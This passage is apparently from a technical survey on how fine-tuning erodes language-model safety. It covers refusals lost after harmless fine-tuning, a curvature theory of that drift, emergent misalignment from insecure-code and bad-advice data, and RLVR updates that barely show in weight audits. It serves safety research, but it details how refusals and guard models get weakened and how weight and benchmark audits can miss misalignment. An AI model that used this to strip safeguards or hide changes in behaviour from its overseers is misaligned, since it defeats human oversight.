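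A more informative test finds the earliest layer at which a patch works. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the first layer where a patch restored at least half as many refusals as a last-layer patch. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was around layers 15 to 17 of 32. The later layers could still produce a refusal from an undamaged signal, even though fine-tuning had changed them too. This suggests that the important damage can occur well before the last layer, although the comparison is loose because Lee's group fine-tuned on harmful examples and applied the patch at every word of the reply.

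### Getting refusals back

Refusals were also easy to restore. Guo's group brought attack success back to 0% using ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and using 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Zhang and colleagues needed only one safety example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal, which they trained on for ten passes. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples because the API required at least that many. They attribute the quick recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient, whose main directions point almost opposite to those of harmful training.

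Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without changing any weights, by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.8% for Llama Align-256 and from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k. They argue that the model's safety knowledge must have survived, because a fixed phrase can't teach a model anything about safety. That may be right, but a model that simply continued the apology would also refuse more often. A stronger test would be to give the same ten safety examples to a model with no earlier safety training. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, rapid recovery would not show that anything had survived.

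Recovery mostly had little effect on benchmark scores. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, repairing the Llama Align-256 model moved MMLU from 30.6 to 32.7, although BoolQ fell by more than ten points in the Align-10k version. MMLU scores can therefore change almost as little when a model switches from mostly complying to always refusing as they did when it lost its refusals.

### Fine-tuned guard models

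Some developers use a separate guard model to screen requests before they reach the main one. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA. IBM's Granite Guardian changed the most, with its refusal rate falling from 85% to 0%. But all of its outputs became "ambiguous", meaning they neither refused nor complied, so anyone who read a few would have noticed the change. The distance between its average internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts also fell to zero, which suggests that it had stopped distinguishing between inputs at all.

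WildGuard's result is closer to a hidden change. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four sets of harmful requests, and rose on each set. LlamaGuard's refusal rate also rose, from 5% to 15%, but the group measured refusal rates on only 20 prompts, so the increase is two refusals. Their results confirm that harmless training can weaken a guard model, but they did not run a general benchmark, so it is unclear whether ordinary scores would miss the change.

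### What a weight audit would register

Guo's group tracked how curvature changed, which doesn't show where the weights moved, and did not audit the updates. An auditor with the original weights could easily tell that someone had fine-tuned the model, but could learn nothing about refusals from the LoRA update's low rank. Inspecting the training data wouldn't help much either, since it contained only ordinary instructions.

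A more targeted audit might check whether an update overlaps with the directions that safety training used. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading singular vectors of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers and measured how much of each update's squared length lay along those vectors.

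The share was the same for both kinds of training, and no larger than for random directions. But the leading directions had stronger effects. When the group kept only the part of an update along these directions, the math update improved math more than an equally large random part did, and the harmful update made the model more harmful. Removing the directions from an update trained on both math and harmful answers reduced both effects. An auditor could use the leading directions to judge how strongly an update is likely to change a model, but would still have to test the model on harmful requests to find out whether it had stopped refusing.

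## Updates that drift into safety-sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can remove a model's refusals. This is surprising because the model has billions of weights, and refusals seem to depend strongly on only a few combinations of them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning may start out perpendicular to those combinations, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends its path toward them.

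The Fisher matrix F in this argument is an average over safety prompts, so directions that are stiff under F can still be sloppy on a benchmark's questions.

### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer's group start with a null model in which fine-tuning moves the weights a distance η in a random direction g. In n dimensions, the squares of g's coordinates sum to 1 and are all equal on average, so each averages 1/n. Any d perpendicular directions therefore receive about d/n of the update's squared length, and the average cost is

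½η² × average(gᵀFg) = η² trace(F)/2n,

where trace(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues.

Suppose a model has 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, each with an eigenvalue of 100, while all other eigenvalues are zero. A random step of length 0.1 causes an average increase of 0.00000017 nats. A step of the same length along one sensitive direction causes an increase of 0.5 nats, three million times as much.

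Real fine-tuning does far more damage than the null model predicts. Springer's group also cite an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% did almost nothing. This result is consistent with the null model, which predicts that random changes are harmless, though Springer's group count it as evidence against the model. The null model's weak assumption is that training updates are random. Gradients come from text that passes through the same layers as the safety prompts, so they may overlap with the sensitive directions from the first training step. Springer's group treat that as the easy case and ask what happens when the overlap starts near zero.

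### How the path bends

Let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H its Hessian, and P the projection onto the d stiffest eigenvectors of F. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity*: the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. *Initial orthogonality*: the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. *Curvature coupling*: the length of F^½PHg is at least γ.

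F^½ is the matrix whose square is F. Multiplying an update D by F^½ weights each direction by its sensitivity, so half the squared length of F^½D is the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence that D causes.

The derivation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights move at velocity −g. The time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the path accelerates by +Hg:

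θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

Along the sensitive directions, the first term is nearly zero because of initial orthogonality. Curvature coupling makes the second term at least ½γt² after weighting by F^½. The KL cost is half the square of this displacement:

damage ≈ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time t multiplies this damage by 16. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the displacement would grow as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time would multiply the damage by only four.

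A model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, shows how this drift can happen. Let the fine-tuning loss be x + xy, and let the log-odds of refusing a harmful request be 4 − 10y. At the start, the loss slopes only in x, so training lowers x without changing the log-odds of refusal. Once x is negative, raising y reduces the loss through the term xy, so training also begins to raise y, which lowers the log-odds of refusal. Under gradient flow, the exact path at training time t is x = −sinh t, y = cosh t − 1.

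| Time t | x | y | Chance of refusing | KL divergence (nats) | Fourth-power formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.03 | 97.6% | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | 0.13 | 93.8% | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 1 | −1.18 | 0.54 | 19.3% | 1.53 | 0.22 |

The formula works early on and then falls far behind, as it did for the flipped answer in the memorization example.

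### Gaps in the proof

Even a slight initial overlap can cancel the drift for a while. Adding 0.05y to the loss in the example makes y fall at first and return to zero at about t = 0.1. In general, the lower bound on the displacement is positive only after t = 2ε/γ. The appendix includes a factor missing from the main theorem, which changes this time to 2ε√λ₁/γ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. Before then, the initial overlap may itself cause damage that grows as t². But t also has to be small, because the derivation neglects terms of order t³. Unless ε is tiny compared with γ, there may be no period in which the fourth-power law holds.

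The main corollary also counts the curvature twice. It gives the damage as at least proportional to λγ²t⁴, although γ already contains F^½. The proof in the appendix ends with the correct form, γ²t⁴. If 100y replaced 10y in the example, λ and the early damage would both rise a hundredfold, but the stated corollary implies a factor of 10,000.

A more serious problem is that the proof discards an error term. The quadratic formula for KL divergence has an error of third order in the length of the whole update. That length grows as t because most of the movement is along insensitive directions, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

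This can break the result. If the log-odds of refusing are changed to 4 − 10y + 5x², all three conditions still hold with the same λ and γ, because x² is flat at the starting point. But at t = 0.5 the log-odds are 4.08 instead of 2.72, and the damage grows only as t⁸, because the movement in x changes the refusals by as much as the drift in y does, with the opposite sign. With −5x² instead, the two effects add up and the early damage is four times the formula's value. So the conditions make fourth-power growth plausible but don't guarantee it.

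Another appendix partly allows for this by letting the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. It subtracts a correction for this rotation from the displacement. The correction and the drift both grow as t², so the argument works only if the drift is larger than the correction. Springer's group measured neither the drift nor the rotation.

The theory also assumes that the model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, so any change counts as damage. Real models fall short of that. The original Llama chat model in Guo and colleagues' tests complied with some harmful requests, and the math-trained Llama model described earlier became safer on one set of requests. Springer's group also offer a weaker assumption, but it still requires that no small weight change would improve safety to first order.

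The February version called alignment's fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent, but a later abstract of the same work, from June, says only that curvature "can induce" drift into sensitive regions. The June abstract still presents the three conditions as sufficient for degradation, which the example with 5x² contradicts unless the revised conditions are stricter. An online index lists this abstract, apparently by mistake, under Turbal, Metevier and colleagues' *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which Springer co-wrote.

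### The overlap score

Springer's group tested whether sensitivity is low-rank on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labeled safe or unsafe. They compressed the gradient for each weight matrix into 4,096 random combinations of its entries and computed a Fisher matrix from the results. The eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix, but 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the fall within the first hundred is informative. Low rank is also not specific to safety. Guo's group counted the Fisher eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff and found 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

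For the main experiment, Springer's group defined an overlap score for the change D in each weight matrix:

overlap = (RD)ᵀF(RD),

where R is the random compression and F is the compressed Fisher matrix. Without the compression, the score would be twice the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence on the safe answers. An auditor who has the original and fine-tuned weights and a few safe answers can compute it without testing the fine-tuned model on a single request.

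The group fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with one pass over the data for full fine-tuning and three for LoRA. The benign sets were SamSum (summaries of dialogues), 100 random Alpaca instructions and 100 GSM8K math problems. "Alpaca Top 100" contained ordinary instructions that an earlier study had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful training. One set contained risky financial advice, another contained bad medical advice, and Pure Bad contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated, from 1 (harmless) to 5, the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

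| Harmfulness after training on | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
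| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice datasets produced overlap scores similar to Pure Bad's, while the three benign datasets scored substantially lower. In LLaMA, the scores matched harmfulness well except for Alpaca Top 100, which raised harmfulness to 3.70 even though its overlap did not clearly stand out from that of the benign datasets. An auditor would most need the score in this case, because nothing in the training text looks suspicious.

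In Qwen, the overlap score also failed to predict much of the damage from GSM8K, a set of math problems. The group classes GSM8K as low-overlap, but full fine-tuning on it raised harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 from risky financial advice. Under LoRA, overlap and harmfulness showed no clear relation in either model. LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on either SamSum or GSM8K, which contradicts the group's conclusion that every fine-tuning run increased harmfulness.

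The compression may explain some of these failures. Squaring its errors adds roughly ‖D‖² trace(F)/4,096 to the score, where ‖D‖ is the length of the update. For a random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 4,096 times the true overlap. When the true overlap is small, the score therefore mostly measures how far the weights moved. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that distance poorly predicts the loss of broad capabilities, because updates of similar length can have very different effects. Comparing updates rescaled to the same length, or using more random combinations, would show how much of the separation between datasets is real.

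Springer's group also suspect projection noise in the Alpaca case. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original model's Fisher matrix less relevant. However, the quadratic formula depends only on the change in the weights, so LoRA should make no difference if that change is small enough for the formula to hold. The LoRA updates may have been too large for it. The group report no general benchmark scores for these models, so it is unclear whether ordinary testing would have caught the behavioral changes.

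### Has anyone measured the fourth-power law?

Springer's group rated models only at the end of training, so their experiments can't show how fast the damage grew. A direct test would be to save a model at many points during fine-tuning and measure each saved version's KL divergence from the original on safety prompts. Plotted against training time on logarithmic axes, the divergence would follow a line with a slope of 4 if the update drifted into safety-sensitive directions as predicted, or a slope of 2 if it overlapped with them from the start.

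The group cites reports of sudden safety failures as support for the law. But a steady change can also look sudden if you count only refusals. If the log-odds of refusing start at 4 and fall by 1 at each step, the chance of refusing goes from 98% to 95%, 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%. Fourth-power growth also starts more slowly than quadratic growth, so it explains a delay better than an immediate collapse. One of the studies the group cites found that refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps.

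They also did not measure curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation. That is certainly true of the full Hessian of a language model, but the condition requires only the product Hg, which takes two gradients to estimate, as in the Lanczos methods. Rounding errors might spoil the estimate in a large model, but the amount of computation would not prevent anyone from trying it on models of this size.

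*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* comes closest to a later test. It fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a mixture of new data and pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone, and the new behavior faded. At each step, it split the rise in loss on the new data into parts due to slope and curvature. Curvature mattered more when the original mixture contained a larger share of new data, and the loss was sharply curved specifically along the direction of the later training.

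This confirms that curvature can erase behavior even when the gradients of the two tasks don't conflict, but it doesn't confirm that the update path bends. The curvature in that experiment is that of the old behavior's loss, whereas Springer's drift comes from the curvature of the new task's loss. A straight path along a stiff direction of the old behavior would produce the same result. At a minimum of the old loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so an update can move along a stiff direction without any gradient conflict.

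Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* that, during stochastic gradient descent, the gradient's alignment with the stiffest directions of the loss first falls, then rises and stays high. This supports the more general point that overlap can change during training. However, these are the stiff directions of the loss that training minimizes, and they may have little to do with refusals.

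If the curvature of the fine-tuning loss causes the drift, training toward flatter regions of that loss should reduce the drift. Guo and colleagues tried such a method, ASAM, for other reasons. After 100 Alpaca examples, it lowered attack success on Qwen Align-256 from 72.4% to 18.7%, but on the Llama version only from 85.7% to 77.6%. With 5,000 examples, the benefit in Qwen shrank to 17 percentage points. After 100 examples, MMLU also fell less under ASAM in both models, so the method may just have changed the models less overall.

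### Overlap from the first step

Fine-tuning can also change unrelated answers without any bending. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, analyze this for models trained with squared error. Take a linear model and one training example whose output has gradient j with respect to the weights. To change that output by r, gradient descent makes the smallest update that is sufficient, D = rj/‖j‖². The output for another input, with gradient e, then changes by

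e·D = r(e·j)/‖j‖².

If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.1, the other output changes by a tenth of r. Two random vectors in 3 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00002.

Awasthi and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models that fine-tuning changes only slightly. They prove a lower bound on the average change in outputs on other inputs, which depends on how strongly those outputs respond to the parameter directions that the training examples span. Keeping the update short does not prevent these side effects, because learning the new answers requires a minimum length. In their experiments on linear and simple nonlinear models, the side effects tracked this sensitivity, while similarity between the inputs themselves did not predict them. They did not test language models. The bound also uses the spanned direction to which the outputs respond least,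 so it weakens as the number of training examples grows.

For refusals, this account predicts that damage starts immediately and grows as t². Few existing results can separate it from the drift account. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that models trained on examples with large gradients kept only 62–72% of their alignment, compared with 83–88% for examples with moderate gradients. It attributes the loss to a pull back toward the pretrained model. In Llama, the large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence of 0.51 instead of 0.68, and further from its aligned version, at 0.14 instead of 0.06. But both accounts predict more harm from larger gradients, because doubling the gradient's length quadruples the predicted damage whether it comes from drift or from initial overlap.

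Ponkshe and colleagues found that finished updates overlap no more with the leading directions of safety training than with random ones. This is weak evidence against drift. A systematic pull toward the safety directions should have increased the overlap, but the directions in which safety training moved the weights most may not be the ones to which refusals are most sensitive.

Their results are more discouraging for defenses that block such directions. Removing the leading directions from the update trained on both math and harmful answers reduced math accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions, yet harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

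Springer's group also object to these defenses because a projection computed once at the start of training goes out of date. But if training applies even a fixed projection at every step, as CrispEdit does to protect general ability, the weights never move along the blocked directions, however curved the fine-tuning loss is. In the two-weight example, y would stay at zero. Refusals can still come to depend on other directions, though. If the log-odds of refusing are 4 − 10y − 5x², blocking y leaves x free to fall to −1 by t = 1, and the chance of refusing drops from 98% to 27%. Preventing this requires recomputing the sensitive directions during training.

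## Narrow and broad misalignment learned from the same data

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In one example, a user says they are bored, and the model suggests looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy.

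The group calls this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends a good deal on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the GPT-4o rate was only 6% on 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance.

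Control models did not show similar behavior when trained on secure code, on the same insecure code explicitly requested by the user (for a class, say), or on compliance with harmful requests. The models trained on unrequested insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so the attack success rates used in the last two sections could easily miss this change.

Code is not the only trigger. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, which produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. (Two of these are the advice datasets to which Springer's group gave high overlap scores.)

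### Two ways to fit bad medical advice

A model trained on bad medical answers could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or on any subject, and both solutions fit the training data. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) examines why models learn the broad solution. It found that the broad solution is more stable and needs a smaller change to the weights, measured by length, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

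A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the broad solution can be shorter than the narrow one. Let the log-odds of a bad answer be −4 + 2x + y for medical questions and −4 + 2x for all others, so x affects every subject and y affects only medicine. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning has to raise the medical log-odds to 2, which requires 2x + y = 6.

| | x | y | Length of update | Bad medical answers | Bad answers elsewhere |
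|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Narrow solution | 0 | 6 | 6 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Broad solution | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 69.0% |

The training loss depends only on 2x + y, so it is the same for both solutions. Its gradient is always parallel to (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero reaches the broad solution. That solution is also the shortest update that works, as in the linear model of Awasthi and colleagues.

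The narrow and broad solutions differ along the direction (1, −2), which leaves 2x + y unchanged. This direction is perfectly flat on medical questions and steep on all others. With medical questions as the reference distribution, the direction that separates a model that gives bad medical advice from a generally malicious one is therefore maximally sloppy.

How far the bad behavior spreads depends on how much the model relies on shared weights. If the medical log-odds were −4 + x + 2y and the others −4 + x, the shortest update would raise the rate of bad answers outside medicine to only 5.7%. Consistent with this, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in six synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that the aligned model had learned well, possibly because such tasks use computations that several domains share.

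### Getting a model to learn the narrow solution

Kaczér and colleagues looked for ways to prevent broad misalignment while letting a model learn the narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad answers from four domains. One method added a KL penalty to the loss to discourage the model from departing from its original predictions on the training data. Another added harmless requests with ordinary answers, equal to 5% of the training set.

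The most successful version of the second method chose those examples using several models that the group had deliberately misaligned on other domains. The group looked for answers that were much less likely under these models than under the aligned model. They discarded refusals, which had dominated the ranking by this difference and made the trained models less coherent.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, then to questions from the training domain.

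| Training domain | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty | With selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The selected examples removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every domain and left the narrow behavior nearly unchanged. A developer who tested only medical questions would see rates of 51.7% and 52.4% and conclude that the two medical models were about the same. But the models differ clearly on eight unrelated questions, each asked in three formats. The rates are based on judged answers rather than training losses, and each comes from a single run, but a difference as large as 19.8% versus 1.5% is unlikely to be noise.

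The KL penalty also reduced broad misalignment, but it removed much of the narrow behavior too. This may be because, as in the two-weight model, a penalty computed on medical text depends only on 2x + y, just like the loss. Such a penalty can limit how much the model changes but can't steer it toward the narrow solution. Harmless examples from other subjects penalize x directly.

The narrow solution may not last. Kaczér's group also reports Soligo's finding that misalignment spreads again after minimal further training without the KL penalty. In the two-weight model, further training toward worse medical answers again moves x twice as fast as y.

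People testing language models could also use Kaczér's ranking as something like Apgar's list of candidate experiments, provided they already have examples of the kind of misbehavior they are looking for.

### What the training loss does reveal

Without such interventions, the narrow solution seems hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They hoped some runs would settle in a different minimum, with a similar or lower training loss but better answers to broad questions. They found no meaningful cases of this, and the apparent differences shrank as they sampled more answers.

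In most of their experiments, a lower loss on the narrow data went with more broad misalignment. Among ordinary runs, the loss therefore indicates how far training has moved a model toward broad misalignment. But the loss alone can't distinguish a model trained in the ordinary way from one steered to the narrow solution.

Broad questions are a better test, but their format matters. Some of Betley's models showed no emergent misalignment on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data. The group also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, so broad questions without the trigger would not expose them.

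Two existing benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Machiavelli, detected the change in the insecure-code models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Machiavelli tests for ethical violations in social situations. Some existing benchmarks can therefore detect emergent misalignment even though the narrow loss does not reveal it.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested for misalignment without generating text, by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. Relative to the original model, the medical, financial and sports models each shifted toward the misaligned answer on nine of ten validation pairs. The fixed answers came from the medical model, so the test may be less sensitive to other kinds of misalignment.

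### Is the stable solution in a flat region?

A solution is stable if adding noise to the weights raises the loss only slowly. How much noise each solution receives affects whether we can conclude that the broad solution lies in a flatter region.

In the two-weight model, random noise of length 0.3 typically shifts the medical log-odds by about 0.47 at either solution, because the curvature on medical questions is the same at both. If the noise is instead 10% as long as the update, the typical shift is 0.42 for the broad solution and 0.95 for the narrow one. The broad solution looks more than twice as stable in this test only because its update is shorter and so gets less noise.

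Even a real difference in flatness on the narrow data would not mean that the broad update was sloppy on ordinary text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Nadaf extracted eight weight-space directions shared by the updates of three published misaligned models, all based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then moved the original model along each direction and measured the KL divergence on 64 passages of reference text.

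The divergence grew as the distance to the power 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions. This rules out a perfectly flat direction, along which the quadratic term would vanish and the power would be higher. A sloppy direction is still possible, because a small eigenvalue also gives a power of 2, but with a small coefficient.

Nadaf also reports that the total curvature along the shared directions is 6.92 times the total along eight random ones, and concludes that the structure is unusually stiff. But a direction seven times stiffer than a random one could still be very sloppy. In the earlier example with 3 billion weights, a sensitive direction was three million times stiffer than a random one.

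The estimate is also open to doubt because it uses the squared gradient of the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero at the original weights, as the derivation of the quadratic formula showed. A measurement at those weights would contain only rounding error, and the reported values, between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵, are small enough that this may have happened. A measurement slightly away from the original weights would scale with the square of the curvature, so a ratio of 6.92 would mean that the curvatures differ by a factor of about 2.6. Comparing the KL divergences for equal steps along both sets of directions would avoid the problem.

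Nadaf notes another gap, which is that nobody has repeated the measurement with directions taken from harmless fine-tuning. Those might be just as stiff.

### What misaligned models have in common

Models misaligned on different data resemble one another. Nadaf cites two findings from 2025. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues found that independently trained models shift their internal signals in nearly the same direction. Arturi and colleagues found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. When Nadaf compared the medical, financial and sports models, the shifts in their internal signals scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

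However, when Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from moving along the eight shared weight directions, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Removing a related four-dimensional subspace from the model's internal signals during training cut the rate from 27.7% to zero. But the model then gave no bad advice in its training domain either, so this did not produce a narrow solution.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had more success with individual weights. They estimated how much deleting each weight would change the loss on bad answers from an already misaligned model, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of that loss. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice.

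Broad misalignment fell in all three domains tested, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. Deleting weights chosen from one domain often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Deleting random weights, or weights that support answers to harmful requests, did not have this effect. These results are the best evidence that the broad solution depends on parameters shared across domains that the narrow solution does not require.

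The first training step also overlaps with the broad behavior, as the spillover account in the previous section predicts. Nadaf compared the first step of several fine-tuning runs with the direction that most increases the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.000003 for a random direction. But it was 0.023 for harmless chat, so the overlap can't explain why bad data cause so much more misalignment than harmless data.

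The length of the update is misleading to an auditor here. If the narrow solution has the longer update, an alarm triggered by large weight changes would flag the less dangerous of two models that do equally well on the narrow task. Comparing the update's direction with those of known misaligned models is more promising.

### Doubts about the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Data in plain language seem to cause emergent misalignment in smaller models, based on Kaczér's results at 7 billion parameters.

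They also saved each model repeatedly during training and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. If the misalignment really began that late, ordinary training passes close to a narrow solution on its way to the broad one, and stopping early would keep it. But the misalignment may have been present before it was statistically significant. Betley and colleagues saw the misalignment of secure-code and insecure-code models diverge after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving, and they doubt that early stopping would help.

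*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rates also change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an artifact of response length. After the lengths were evened out, the same models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

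## Reinforcement learning that barely changes the weight spectrum

Most of the fine-tuning described so far was supervised, meaning someone supplied the answers and training made them more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to questions, a program checks them (for example, by comparing the last line of a math solution with the correct number), and training makes the ones that pass more likely. RLVR can greatly improve a model's reasoning while leaving most of its stored weights and nearly all of their singular values unchanged. It therefore looks like a promising way for a large change in behavior to escape a weight audit.

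GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each question from the model and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the simplest version gives it a weight of 0.75 in the update and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25. If all four are right or all are wrong, the question has no effect. RLVR only reweights answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas supervised training can push a model toward text it would almost never write.

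### Unchanged weights and 16-bit rounding

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models with the models they started from. RLVR left 36–92% of the stored weights exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised training. In the fairest comparison, two models that started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached similar math scores, but RLVR left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and supervised training left 18.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RLVR mostly changes the middle layers, while supervised training also substantially changes the output layer.

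"Unchanged" refers to the value stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values differ by 0.4–0.8%. For a weight near 0.02, the gap is 0.00012, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Zhu's group used a learning rate of 0.000001 in their own runs. At that rate, the optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so changing the stored value takes around 60 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which these small steps add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one GRPO step to the next, although the small changes accumulated and eventually appeared in the 16-bit weights.

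Many of the "unchanged" weights therefore probably moved, but by too little to show after rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Rounding can produce the same pattern without reinforcement learning. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained a small Qwen model without the 32-bit copy, using supervised training at a low learning rate, and 99% of its weights stayed unchanged.

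The number of unchanged weights thus depends heavily on step size and number format, and is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Even a high number doesn't hide the training. The sparsest update in Zhu's comparison left 91.7% of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, but about 2.5 billion still differed from the original.

### How far the singular values and vectors move

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. They gave the base model supervised training in math, then trained one copy of the result further with RLVR and another with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a stronger model gives feedback on every token.

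| | Weights unchanged | Rotation of leading singular vectors | Relative change in singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 8.1% | above 10° | about 0.001 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 1° | about 0.0001 |
| RLVR | 77.2% | below 0.5° | about 0.00001 |

The rotation is the angle between the spaces that a matrix's leading singular vectors span before and after training, here for one representative layer.

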